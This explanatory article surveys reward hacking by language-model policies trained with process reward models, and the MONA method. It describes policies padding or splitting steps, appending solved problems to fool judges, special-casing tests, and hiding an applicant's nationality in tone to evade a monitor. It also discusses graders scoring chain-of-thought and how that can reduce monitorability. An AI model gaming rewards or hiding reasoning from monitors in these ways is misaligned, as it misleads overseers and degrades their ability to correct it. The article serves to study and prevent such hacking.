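Before training any policy, Tiwari and colleagues edited existing solutions and compared the scores, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of both PRMs. Rewording, padding, shortening or reordering a solution rightly had little effect, lowering its average score by 0.04 or less. Changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution lowered the score by 0.85 with Qwen and 0.45 with Skywork. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered it by 0.78 with Qwen but only 0.15 with Skywork. Deleting the question lowered it by only 0.07 with Qwen and 0.20 with Skywork, so both PRMs could give a solution a high score without the question it was meant to answer. The results for swapping in an unrelated question conflict. The reported averages show a larger penalty from Qwen, while the plotted scores show a strong penalty from Skywork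 and almost none from Qwen.

*Reward Under Attack* concludes that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. This fits Skywork better than Qwen, which caught most of the wrong numbers and false assumptions. Qwen's failure is arguably more worrying, because a model that is good at finding bad steps can still be useless as a training target if the policy can avoid writing any steps.

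A third test searched for strings of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. A 100-token string, largely connectives such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the small Skywork model's average score on eight new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Qwen resisted this attack best, yet it was the model that the policy exploited within 100 steps. Under the minimum rule, an added string has to raise the PRM's score for the flawed step, whereas a policy can leave that step out. The search against Qwen may also have failed to optimise the string, since the score ended below its starting value even on the solutions used in the search.

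The training experiment is limited by its small sample of two PRMs and by its starting policy, which could solve almost none of the problems. When every response in a group is wrong, even a perfect judge has no correct one to prefer, so hacking may have been the only way to gain much reward. The experiment shows what the two PRMs reward, but not how often a policy with a realistic chance of improving would also learn to hack them.

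A larger policy isn't necessarily safer, though. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained several policies and tested them on mathematics benchmarks. With a PRM trained on labelled steps, training collapsed within 50 iterations for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. A PRM trained without labels did better on the smaller policy, which ended up 4 points more accurate than one trained on verifiable rewards. But another 7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked both PRMs before training finished.

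### Paying for steps that do nothing

In 2024, Gao, Xu and colleagues documented a slower version of the problem when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. The policy received a reward for a correct final answer, plus the PRM's score for every step.

The policy learned to write many short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 although none of them did any mathematics. Later steps were single words or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the total came to 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 in these experiments, so about 40 nonsense steps at 0.13 each would have earned as much as a correct answer.

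Summing the scores made the exploit earn so much reward, but the scores themselves were also flawed. A PRM that measured each step's contribution would have given "Understand pattern" a score near zero.

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies, which they call clip and delta. If $p_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, the step receives

$$\text{clip:}\quad r_k=\min(p_k-\eta,\;0)\qquad\qquad \text{delta:}\quad r_k=p_k-p_{k+1}$$

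Clip gives zero to a step that scores above the threshold $\eta$ and a penalty to any other step, so adding steps can't raise the total reward. If $\eta$ is 0.9, "Understand pattern" gets zero and a nonsense step that scores 0.13 gets a penalty of 0.77.

With delta, each step's process reward is its own score minus the next step's. The last step gets no process reward, because the check on the final answer covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. From any earlier step onwards, the later scores cancel and the process rewards add up to that step's own score. A step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for how many steps follow it.

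| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + raw PRM scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer + clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer + delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer + clip and delta | 31.4% |

The figure for raw PRM scores comes from the end of the first pass through the data, because accuracy got even worse later. The two remedies undid the damage, but together they improved on the plain reward for correct answers by less than a point, which could be chance on a single model. Gao and colleagues also found gains on five other models, with one exception on one measure. More familiar remedies, such as a fixed penalty per step or a reward normalised for length, looked weaker because they could still rank a correct solution padded with repetition above the original.

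The same exploit exists in programming. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) used a PRM that scores each line of code, which created an incentive for the policy to write extra lines and needless comments. A comment can be true and relevant without helping the program work. The remedy was to normalise the reward for length and label comments as neutral, so that they earned nothing. With these safeguards, the PRM improved results most when it was used both to supply rewards and to initialise PPO's value model.

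### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, intermediate steps are hard to check, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process.

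DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with rules that checked only the final answer and the format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which shows that a strong enough model can learn long reasoning without scores for its steps. Tiwari and colleagues' policy never got past 4% on the same problems, but R1-Zero started from a vastly larger model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rewards.

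R1-Zero's reasoning also shows why steps are hard to define and label. It ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens and often revisited an earlier claim. A wrong step that the policy later corrects is a fault under one meaning of the score but may be almost harmless under the other.

*DeepSeek-R1* raises the objection about hacking against all neural reward models, including those that score outcomes. DeepSeek did use reward models to score whole responses to general requests, where no rule could check the answer, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to hacking. The paper grants that PRMs are good at reranking finished responses and guiding a search, and says that DeepSeek's failures with them don't prove the approach unworkable. It gives no figures for the PRM experiments, so outsiders can't tell how close they came to working. The cost of labels may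 also be less of an obstacle now, since newer methods such as *ScalePRM* (2025) aim to produce them without human annotators or known answers.

### When process rewards have worked

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, found a way to keep retraining the PRM without labelling any steps. Their method, PRIME, builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The PRM is a language model $\pi_\phi$, and the reward $r_t$ for a token is its implicit reward, the same kind of log-ratio as in DPO. The sum of these rewards gives an estimate of the chance that the answer is right:

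$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)$$

Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that $P(\text{correct})$ is high for responses with right answers and low for the others. The labels apply only to whole responses, but the sum can be split at any token to give a score for each step.

During RL, the policy writes new responses, a rule checks their answers, and the results update both the policy and the PRM. If the policy started to write only a cheerful opening line, the rule would mark those responses wrong, and the PRM would learn to score the line lower. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the advantage as combining these process rewards with the outcome reward.

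PRIME improved on its starting model, which had already been trained on example solutions, by an average of 15.1% across several reasoning benchmarks. The final model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks after training on a tenth as much data. The 15.1% includes everything RL contributed, so it doesn't show how much the process rewards added to the outcome rewards.

It's also unclear how well such a PRM can judge individual steps. It learns only from whether answers are right, so training rewards bad reasoning that reaches a right answer, and the false sentence in the leap-year answer would pass. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits the score of the complete response, but the method then uses scores for unfinished responses, which have not been checked against any label. However, adding step labels to the training data did not improve the PRM in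 *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*.

Most of the successful set-ups correct the PRM in some way. PRIME updates it on the policy's latest responses. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* trains a new PRM each round on attempts by an improved policy. Cheng and colleagues instead mixed in verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems, and the clip and delta experiments included a check of every final answer.

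A verifiable reward helps only if the step scores can't outweigh it. Gao and colleagues' policy collapsed despite a reward for correct answers, because it could get more reward from filler than from being right. Clip and delta worked by limiting the reward available from steps. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of their process rewards, training collapsed even though they kept the verifiable rewards.

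Another option is to verify the steps themselves. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a PRM brings back the learned, exploitable judge that verifiable rewards had removed. It replaces that judge with program checks based on the input and output types each operation declares. Fluent wording can't fool a check that a step returns a date, but the check still accepts a wrong date.

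All these corrections depend on an answer that a rule can check, which most requests to a chat model don't have. PRIME needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) relaxes that condition by learning step rewards from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other. If a rater or a reward model has to decide which attempt is better, the step scores will not account for anything that judge misses.

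## What if the policy decides where a unit ends?

To score parts of a response, a developer has to divide it, usually at something the policy wrote, such as a line break or a step tag. The policy can then raise its reward by moving the divisions, without improving what it says. Unlike padding, this requires no new text. In the leap-year answer, "One day takes you to 29 February, and three more take you to 3 March" contains two steps. If each correct line earns a point, a policy that puts a line break between the steps earns two points instead of one for the same words.

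How much the policy gains by moving a boundary between units depends on the aggregation rule. If a solution has three correct steps that score 1 each and a wrong step that scores 0, the policy could split each correct step into three. It could also merge everything into one long step and benefit if the judge overlooks the mistake.

| The same solution, cut differently | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
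| Three correct steps, one wrong | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Nine correct steps, one wrong | 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One step, and the judge sees the mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step, and the judge misses the mistake | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If unit scores are summed or averaged, the policy can raise its reward by splitting units. If they are averaged or the minimum is taken, it can also gain by merging units, but only if merging hides the mistake. Rewarding changes in a running score avoids both problems, because the total doesn't depend on where the cuts fall. Even then, the judge has to give the same text the same score however the policy lays it out.

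### Who controls the cut

Researchers don't agree on what a reasoning step is. *TRACES* (2026), which labels steps so that a model can stop reasoning early, found no consensus in the literature, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) says the field has no principled way to tell where a thought begins and ends. Current segmenters differ in how much control they leave to the policy over where a step ends.

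| Segmenter | What sets the boundary | How the policy can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation or line breaks | A fixed rule applied to the policy's layout | Change the layout |
| Cue words such as "thus" | A fixed rule applied to the policy's wording | Use the words more or less often |
| Step tags | The policy | Write more or fewer tags |
| Fixed token windows | The developer | Only by changing the text's length |
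| Uncertainty of a frozen model | A model that training doesn't change | Choose more or less predictable words |
| Uncertainty of the policy | The policy's own probabilities | Become more or less certain |
| A separate model | That model's reading of the text | Write in a way that leads it to cut differently |

According to *PDCR* (2026), the most common way to divide a response into steps is a simple rule that starts a new step at each line break or at the end of each sentence. The rule needs almost no computation and works with any model, but the policy controls the layout and can therefore change where steps end. Cheng and colleagues found policies that packed whole solutions into one step by leaving out blank lines.

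Rules based on cue words are meant to follow the meaning more closely. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) cuts reasoning near words such as "however", "so" and "wait", which often appear where one step ends and another starts. *ATTNPO* (2026) counts words like "First" as boundaries only after a blank line, and joins a segment that opens with "Therefore" to the one before it. "Wait" starts a new segment anywhere, because it often introduces a needless re-check, which the method is meant to penalise separately. A re-check that opens with some other word stays attached to the text before it, so the penalty depends partly on vocabulary.

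Step tags are easier for a program to parse, but the policy has to learn to write them. *PRPO* (2026) notes that markers such as "Step" work poorly when a model hasn't learned to produce them at every stage. Once the policy has learned to write the tags, it fully controls the number of units.

Fixed windows are at the other extreme. If every 50 tokens form a unit, the policy can't get another unit without writing more, but the cuts ignore meaning. A window might end after "Leap years come every four years, without", leaving the judge to score an unfinished claim. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* warns that PRMs can penalise a valid partial step because the cut fell at an awkward point. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also objects to fixed lengths and preset markers, because neither reliably puts cuts where the model makes a real decision. Its method cuts where a model is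 unsure of the next word, and the paper reports that building a PRM this way cost over 30% less than building existing open-source ones.

When segments are cut according to a model's uncertainty, it matters which model is used. Yin and colleagues used the frozen starting model, so the policy can write more surprising text but can't change how surprise is measured. Their correction for a segment's position still gives the policy a way to influence rewards, though a smaller one. Adding segments at the end moves every earlier segment to a lower fraction of the response, which changes the earlier segments' rewards even though their text stays the same.

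*PRPO* measures uncertainty during training and acknowledges that the cuts could become less reliable if the policy grows more certain. It cites evidence that uncertainty tends to rise further at tokens where it was already high and to stay level elsewhere, which should make the boundaries clearer. But that evidence describes how uncertainty usually behaves in training, and a policy that gets more reward for having more boundaries has an incentive to behave differently. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) sets a minimum distance between cuts and allows them only at the ends of sentences, which limits how many units a policy can create from a given amount of text. *TRACES* notes a practical problem with uncertainty-based cuts, which often split a step between two equations.

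If a separate model divides responses into units, the policy can't use layout to influence the divisions, provided the developer removes the layout first. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) replaced all line breaks with spaces before asking language models to divide solutions into steps, because blank lines had broken up connected ideas and produced far too many steps to annotate. However, it did this to prepare training data, and then trained a model to write its own separators. If that model were used as the policy in RL, the policy would again control where units end.

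*A Survey of Process Reward Models* recommends that future models learn to mark their own units with special boundary tokens. These boundaries would probably match the reasoning better than line breaks do. They would be safest where the total reward doesn't depend on the number of units.

### Adding a problem that was already solved

*ScalePRM*, by Rahman and colleagues, gives the fullest account of policies exploiting boundaries. Its aim was to train process reward models (PRMs) without known answers. For each mathematics problem, one language model wrote eight solutions and a larger one checked each solution 16 times, step by step. Combining the 16 verdicts on each step gave the training labels. A PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. A PRM trained with access to the right answers scored 66.4, and GPT-4o scored 61.9.

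Rahman and colleagues then used such judges to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO. The policy had already learned from 113,000 example solutions to put each step between tags. They compared three judges that each gave a final yes-or-no verdict on the solution. One gave only the verdict, one first marked every step right or wrong, and one also explained each mark.

In the simplest design, only the final verdict counted. Without any rules about format, the policy learned to try the problem it was given and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. The judge scored the added problem. In one example, the right answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and got the full reward of 1.0.

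With both judges that scored steps, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy fell to near zero. The judge that gave only a verdict seemed to work until about update 400 but then failed too, so scoring steps didn't cause this exploit. The scored unit was the whole response, and the policy determined how much went into it.

The remedy was a format check that gives a response no reward unless it has exactly one answer tag and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. A program can enforce these rules without evaluating the mathematics, and the check stops the policy from extending the response past the problem it was asked to solve.

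### More steps for the same solution

A second design rewarded the share of correct steps as well as the verdict. If the judge marks $k$ of $n$ steps correct and gives the verdict $v$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), a response in the right format earns

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,v$$

Suppose a four-step solution fails because of one wrong step. It earns $0.4\times\tfrac{3}{4}=0.30$. If the policy splits the three correct steps into nine, it earns $0.4\times\tfrac{9}{10}=0.36$, although the solution is no better.

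GRPO compares responses only with others to the same problem, so a gain of 0.06 from splitting can affect training as strongly as the 0.6 for a correct solution. If all four responses in a group fail, and two earn 0.30 and two earn 0.36, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The push towards splitting is then as strong as the push towards right answers in a group where half the responses are right. Training therefore rewards splitting most directly on hard problems, where every response fails.

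Rahman and colleagues found that the reward and the number of steps rose together. On one problem about number bases, the policy used 19 steps at update 80 and 39 at update 270. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70, but the later one used separate steps for remarks such as the need to understand the notation, and broke simple algebra into several lines. Under the formula, extra steps don't raise the reward for a solution with no wrong steps, so the policy was probably applying a habit that had raised its reward on other problems.

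A third design, which Rahman and colleagues call selective advantage, doesn't reward the share of correct steps at all. It takes the advantage from the final verdict and applies it only where the step's mark agrees:

$$A_{\text{step}} = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } A\ge 0 \text{ and the step is correct}\\ A & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and the step is wrong}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Correct steps in a failed solution are no longer penalized, and wrong steps in a successful one no longer get credit. The false sentence in the leap-year answer would therefore get zero instead of +1.

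Yet the number of steps grew under this design too, with no sign of levelling off, until Rahman and colleagues added a penalty for steps. The judge struggled with long solutions and marked only a few of their steps wrong. The formula gives very little blame to a failed solution with few marked errors, and gives a successful one credit on almost every step. Longer solutions therefore became a way to avoid negative updates, even though the reward had no term for length.

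### One step for the whole solution

Dividing step scores by the number of steps seems like the obvious way to stop a policy from raising its reward by splitting steps. *RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, did this to avoid favoring any particular number of steps. Its judge marks each of the $K$ steps +1 or −1, and each step's score is its mark divided by $K$. A solution whose steps are all correct scores 1 in total, whether it has one step or twenty.

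The preference comes back when the algorithm turns rewards into advantages. It pools the step rewards from every response in the group and calculates their mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The advantage at any point is the sum, over the steps that end there or later, of each reward minus $m$, divided by $s$. At the first step of a fully correct solution, this comes to

$$A_{\text{first}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1/K-m}{s}=\frac{1-Km}{s}$$

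A one-step solution gets $(1-m)/s$ and a five-step solution gets $(1-5m)/s$. Both earn the same total reward, but the algorithm subtracts the mean $m$ once for the first and five times for the second.

The effect can be large enough to change the sign of the advantage. If a group contains only those two solutions, the step rewards are 1 and five times 0.2, so $m$ is 0.33 and $s$ is 0.30. The one-step solution gets an advantage of +2.24, and the first step of the five-step solution gets −2.24. Both solutions are entirely correct, but training discourages the second for using five tags. Subtracting one baseline per response, instead of one per step, would treat them alike.

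If most steps in the group are wrong, $m$ is negative and the formula favours more steps. A policy could therefore learn to split steps while it is weak and merge them once it improves.

When Rahman and colleagues tried this rule without a penalty, the policy did start putting whole solutions inside a single tag. They attribute this to diluted reward, since a single correct step earns 1 while each of five correct steps earns only 0.2. Dilution can't be the full reason, because the five rewards still add up to 1. The repeated subtraction accounts for the rest, much as it did in the one-step hack that Cheng and colleagues reported.

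Merging steps into one tag also hid mistakes. The judge still divided the tag's contents into several steps, and it usually marked the first one correct. Because the reward formula counted tags rather than steps, that one mark gave the entire solution a perfect score.

*RL Tango* guarded against part of this by lowering its judge's reward when the judge's step numbers didn't match the policy's. It also limited what the policy could gain, since most of the advantage came from checking answers against known ones. With GRPO, the weight on step scores started at 0.1 and shrank to 0.001, specifically to reduce the risk of hacking late in training. Rahman and colleagues kept the weight at 0.2 and relied on the judge's verdict alone for the rest. The method in *RL Tango* averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after 200 updates, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. A method can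 evidently succeed with a biased rule if little of the reward depends on that rule.

### What the designs achieved

Rahman and colleagues compared average accuracy on the MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 benchmarks. The first three rows use the judge that explains its marks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict, applied only to steps whose marks agree | 44.0% |
| Verdict plus step scores divided by the number of steps | 41.19% |
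| Verdict only | 41.13% |
| Check against the known answer | 38% |
| Verdict only, from the judge that marks steps without explaining | 34.0% |
| Verdict only, from the judge that doesn't mark steps | 33.53% |
| Random | 29.67% |

The reward that included the share of correct steps did worst of the four designs built on the explaining judge. The top row presumably comes from a run with the step penalty, since the number of steps kept growing in the version without it.

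The lead of 44.0% over 41.13% deserves some caution. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one more solved problem adds 1.1 points to the average. In a separate comparison that used a single answer per problem, the verdict-only policy averaged 45.1% on the same three benchmarks, so the change in how accuracy was measured moved the result more than the change in reward did.

The gap between the judges is harder to dismiss. Marking steps without explaining the marks added almost nothing, while explaining them added 7 points. The policy in that run still received one score for its whole response, so moving its tags could not directly raise its reward. A developer can have the judge assess small units and still reward the policy for a large one, which gave most of the benefit in these experiments.

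The experiments all used mathematics, where Rahman and colleagues could check the policy's answers against the correct ones. They hope to extend the method to creative writing and ethical reasoning, which have no such answers. A policy that appended a well-written paragraph on another topic would then get the same reward of 1.0, and there would be no accuracy curve to reveal the problem.

### The end of the response

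Even when a developer scores only whole responses, the policy chooses one boundary, because it writes the token that ends the response. The usual form of GRPO, which *RL Tango* also uses, averages the update over the tokens of each response. Leaving out the drift penalty and the limits on update size, response $y$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}A_t$$

where $|y|$ is its length in tokens. If a correct response has an advantage of +1, each token gets a weight of 0.01 when the response is 100 tokens long and 0.0025 when it is 400 tokens long. The shorter one is reinforced more strongly per token. For a wrong response, with an advantage of −1, the arithmetic works in the other direction: a long wrong answer gets only a quarter of the discouragement at each token.

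So a policy that is going to give a wrong answer does better to give a long one, even though the reward scores all wrong answers the same. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of the algorithm, removes the division by each response's own length. Cheng and colleagues made a similar change, dividing by the maximum length instead.

The drawback of removing the division is that every token then counts equally, so a 400-token response has four times as much total influence on the update as a 100-token one. But the policy can no longer weaken the penalty on each token of a wrong answer by making the answer longer.

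### Reasoning outside the scored text

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which creates another boundary, between the reasoning and the answer. A developer can show the grader both or only the answer. If the grader sees only the answer, the policy influences what the grader reads, because it decides where the reasoning stops and the answer starts. For example, a rough calculation is harmless in the reasoning but would clutter the answer.

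Leaving the reasoning unscored helps the policy learn, because it can try an idea, find it wrong and drop it without being penalised for a bad step. It also matters for safety, because some developers run automated monitors over the reasoning to look for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reasoning may reveal things, such as an intent to misbehave, that training rewards the policy for leaving out of its final output. If a grader scored the reasoning too, training would reward the policy for making it look good to the grader, and the reasoning could become less informative to a monitor.

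Training still affects text that the grader doesn't score. GRPO credits the reasoning along with the answer, so it reinforces whatever reasoning tends to come before a high score. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes only the direct incentive to write reasoning that pleases the grader.

Developers can also get this boundary wrong by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that automated graders had scored the reasoning in some RL runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear drop in monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning), but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough pressure on the reasoning to reduce monitorability, and says it aims to keep graders from scoring reasoning during RL.

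An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with that analysis, though staff from both organisations contributed to the discussion behind it. The evidence on ordinary RL is also fairly reassuring so far. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that RL at the frontier scales of the time didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. Neither result shows how much a model's reasoning could be scored directly before it stopped being useful to a monitor.

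## How does the size of the unit change what overseers can prevent?

A judge can read all of a chat response before scoring it. An agent runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, perhaps hundreds of times. A developer can score each action, each turn (everything the agent does between two messages from the user) or the whole trajectory. Early actions can change what a judge sees later.

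Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails one of its tests. It moves the failing test into a folder of optional tests, then runs the required tests, which all pass. A judge who looks only at the result sees a working program, but a judge who scores each step has to explain how moving the test will help repair the program. The judge has no good explanation, so the step gets a low score. The argument for judging steps is that the overseer approves methods, and the policy gains nothing from results it reaches by means the overseer didn't understand.

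Suppose another agent reads the error log, writes a careful plan, adds some comments and never repairs anything. Every step looks sensible, and overseers can tell that the program still fails only by checking the result, which is the case for judging outcomes.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*) to prevent the first kind of failure. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

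Ordinary RL chooses the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises its own reward plus the later rewards it leads to:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA drops the sum of later rewards and uses an overseer's forecast in its place:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Training then goes like this:

1. The policy takes an action.
2. The environment or a judge gives any immediate reward, $r^I$.
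3. The overseer estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turns out. This is the approval, $r^A$.
4. The algorithm reinforces the action according to those two numbers only. Rewards for later actions never reach it.

Suppose moving the failing test earns no approval but leads to a later reward of 1, while an honest attempt at a repair earns 0.2 in approval and leads to a later reward of 0.7 on average. Ordinary RL trains the agent on the sum of approval and later reward, so it learns to move the test, which totals 1.0 against 0.9 for the repair. Under MONA, only the approval counts, so the agent learns to attempt the repair.

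Both methods score every action in this example, so the scores are equally frequent. What differs is how far back a reward travels.

| | Later rewards count too | Only the current step's reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| One score at the end | Outcome-based RL | Only the last action has a reward to learn from |
| A score at every step | Ordinary RL with step rewards | MONA |

Unlike rewarding changes in a running score, MONA can change which policy is best, because it removes later rewards. Standard RLHF for chat models is already myopic in this sense when it scores one response and ignores the rest of the conversation.

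Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the agent no incentive, at the moment it acts, to influence later situations or rewards. The agent can still gain by making the current action look better to the overseer than it is.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three settings in which multi-step hacking was possible and easy to detect. In two of them, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash performed two-step tasks, and ordinary RL and MONA received the same rewards.

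In the first, the model turned a description of a programming problem into test cases, then wrote code to solve it. A judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with ordinary RL learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same correct output, followed by code that did little more than pass them. They got a high reward but did badly on better tests held out of training. Models trained with MONA got a lower reward but did better on the held-out tests.

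The model was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They believe this instruction affected what the model explored and learned.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

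The model trained with ordinary RL learned to make nearly perfect decisions with almost no penalties. It hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the applications it rewrote. For example, it praised a Welsh teacher's finances but warned that an English applicant with identical figures had very little disposable income. Changing only the nationality made its decisions much worse, which shows that they depended on it. MONA's decisions were right about 70% of the time, the most that was possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on them.

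In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The results were much the same, and the policy trained with ordinary RL still hid the nationality. They think the model already tended not to mention it before training. The monitor therefore did little to prevent the hack. Because it almost never fired, MONA provided very little reward for training the first step, so the rewritten applications probably stayed much as they were before training.

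The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Each box added 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01. If the intended route takes 5 moves, it scores 0.95. If the route that blocks the camera takes 20, it scores 1.80.

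With accurate approval, a fully myopic agent pushed in one box as intended. Agents became more likely to block the camera as training counted rewards from more future steps. With noisy approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it could do so without hacking for at least one horizon.

In the two language settings, both methods gave every step its own reward, but only ordinary RL learned the hacks. So scoring each step did not by itself prevent multi-step hacking. The settings were simple, though, and the two language settings had only two steps and used a model that is now old.

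### Approval that depends on results

A developer might try to improve the overseer's forecasts by checking what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the rewritten text. The policy again learned to hide nationality in the tone, this time to influence the frozen model. The approval gave the policy the same information that reward from its own later action would have given, even though it received no such reward.

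They list several ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | What can earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Actions that fit the overseer's own plan |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Actions whose use the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer misses |
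| Finishes the task personally and uses the reward | Also hacks that the overseer completes without noticing |
| Has the agent finish in a simulator | Also hacks that work in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish in reality | Any hack that ordinary RL would reward |

MONA's designers expect the second way to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The safer ways rule out more hacks, but also more good ideas. When the Go program AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, top players first took it for a blunder. A human overseer would probably have disapproved of it too, so MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move.

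In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered this drawback too great for the systems of the time, so they advised against training them with MONA and recommended better monitoring first. Some agents now cheat often in Gray Swan's tests, which strengthens the case for caution, but the cheating rates don't show how many of the hacks took several steps.

### A small replication

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval in the camera setting with approval learned from data. Two simple classifiers estimated the chance that an action was part of the intended behaviour and the chance that it was part of the hack, and the approval was the first chance minus the second.

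| | Ordinary RL | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, best run with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data released with the original code, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. The last column comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath also ran most configurations only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, as Heath points out, so the zero in the last column isn't much evidence of safety.

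The learned approval also loses part of MONA's intended benefit, because one of its classifiers has to learn what the hack looks like, whereas MONA is supposed to work even when the overseer can't recognise a hack. A more useful test would be to learn approval from people's forecasts, train for much longer and then check whether the camera trick comes back.

### Steps that only look useful

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the policy sometimes wrote code that checked which test was running and returned the stored answer. The researchers penalized long code, so this hack didn't increase the total reward. They advise developers to choose the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is too small to do unacceptable harm.

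In their blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that a hack in one step is usually less dangerous than one spread over many. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with its evaluation and can't lead it through a long series of unfamiliar situations. They expect most single-step hacks to make an agent useless rather than harmful. But they don't guarantee this, because the path that looks best to people at every step might still end in a serious hack.

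One commenter on the post worried that a computer-using agent would learn actions that look good to its judges but get nothing done. A reply gave the example of booking a restaurant. An overseer might wrongly approve a click on the menu, but would then see that the agent was on the wrong page and approve going back. Such mistakes would make the agent slow, and showing the overseer the immediate result of each action would prevent many of them.

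That answer works for an overseer's occasional mistakes but not for a consistent bias. If an overseer always rates another search above finishing the task, the policy will keep searching. MONA removes the incentive to prolong a task for later approvals, but it can't correct an overseer who prefers the wrong action now.

Research on agents suggests that this is a real problem for step rewards in ordinary RL. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewards for whole trajectories tend to make training more stable, and that step rewards work less well for tasks such as creative writing than for coding. Many reward models also score intermediate steps too optimistically. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues suggest that a shortage of step labels may be one reason step scores are noisy.

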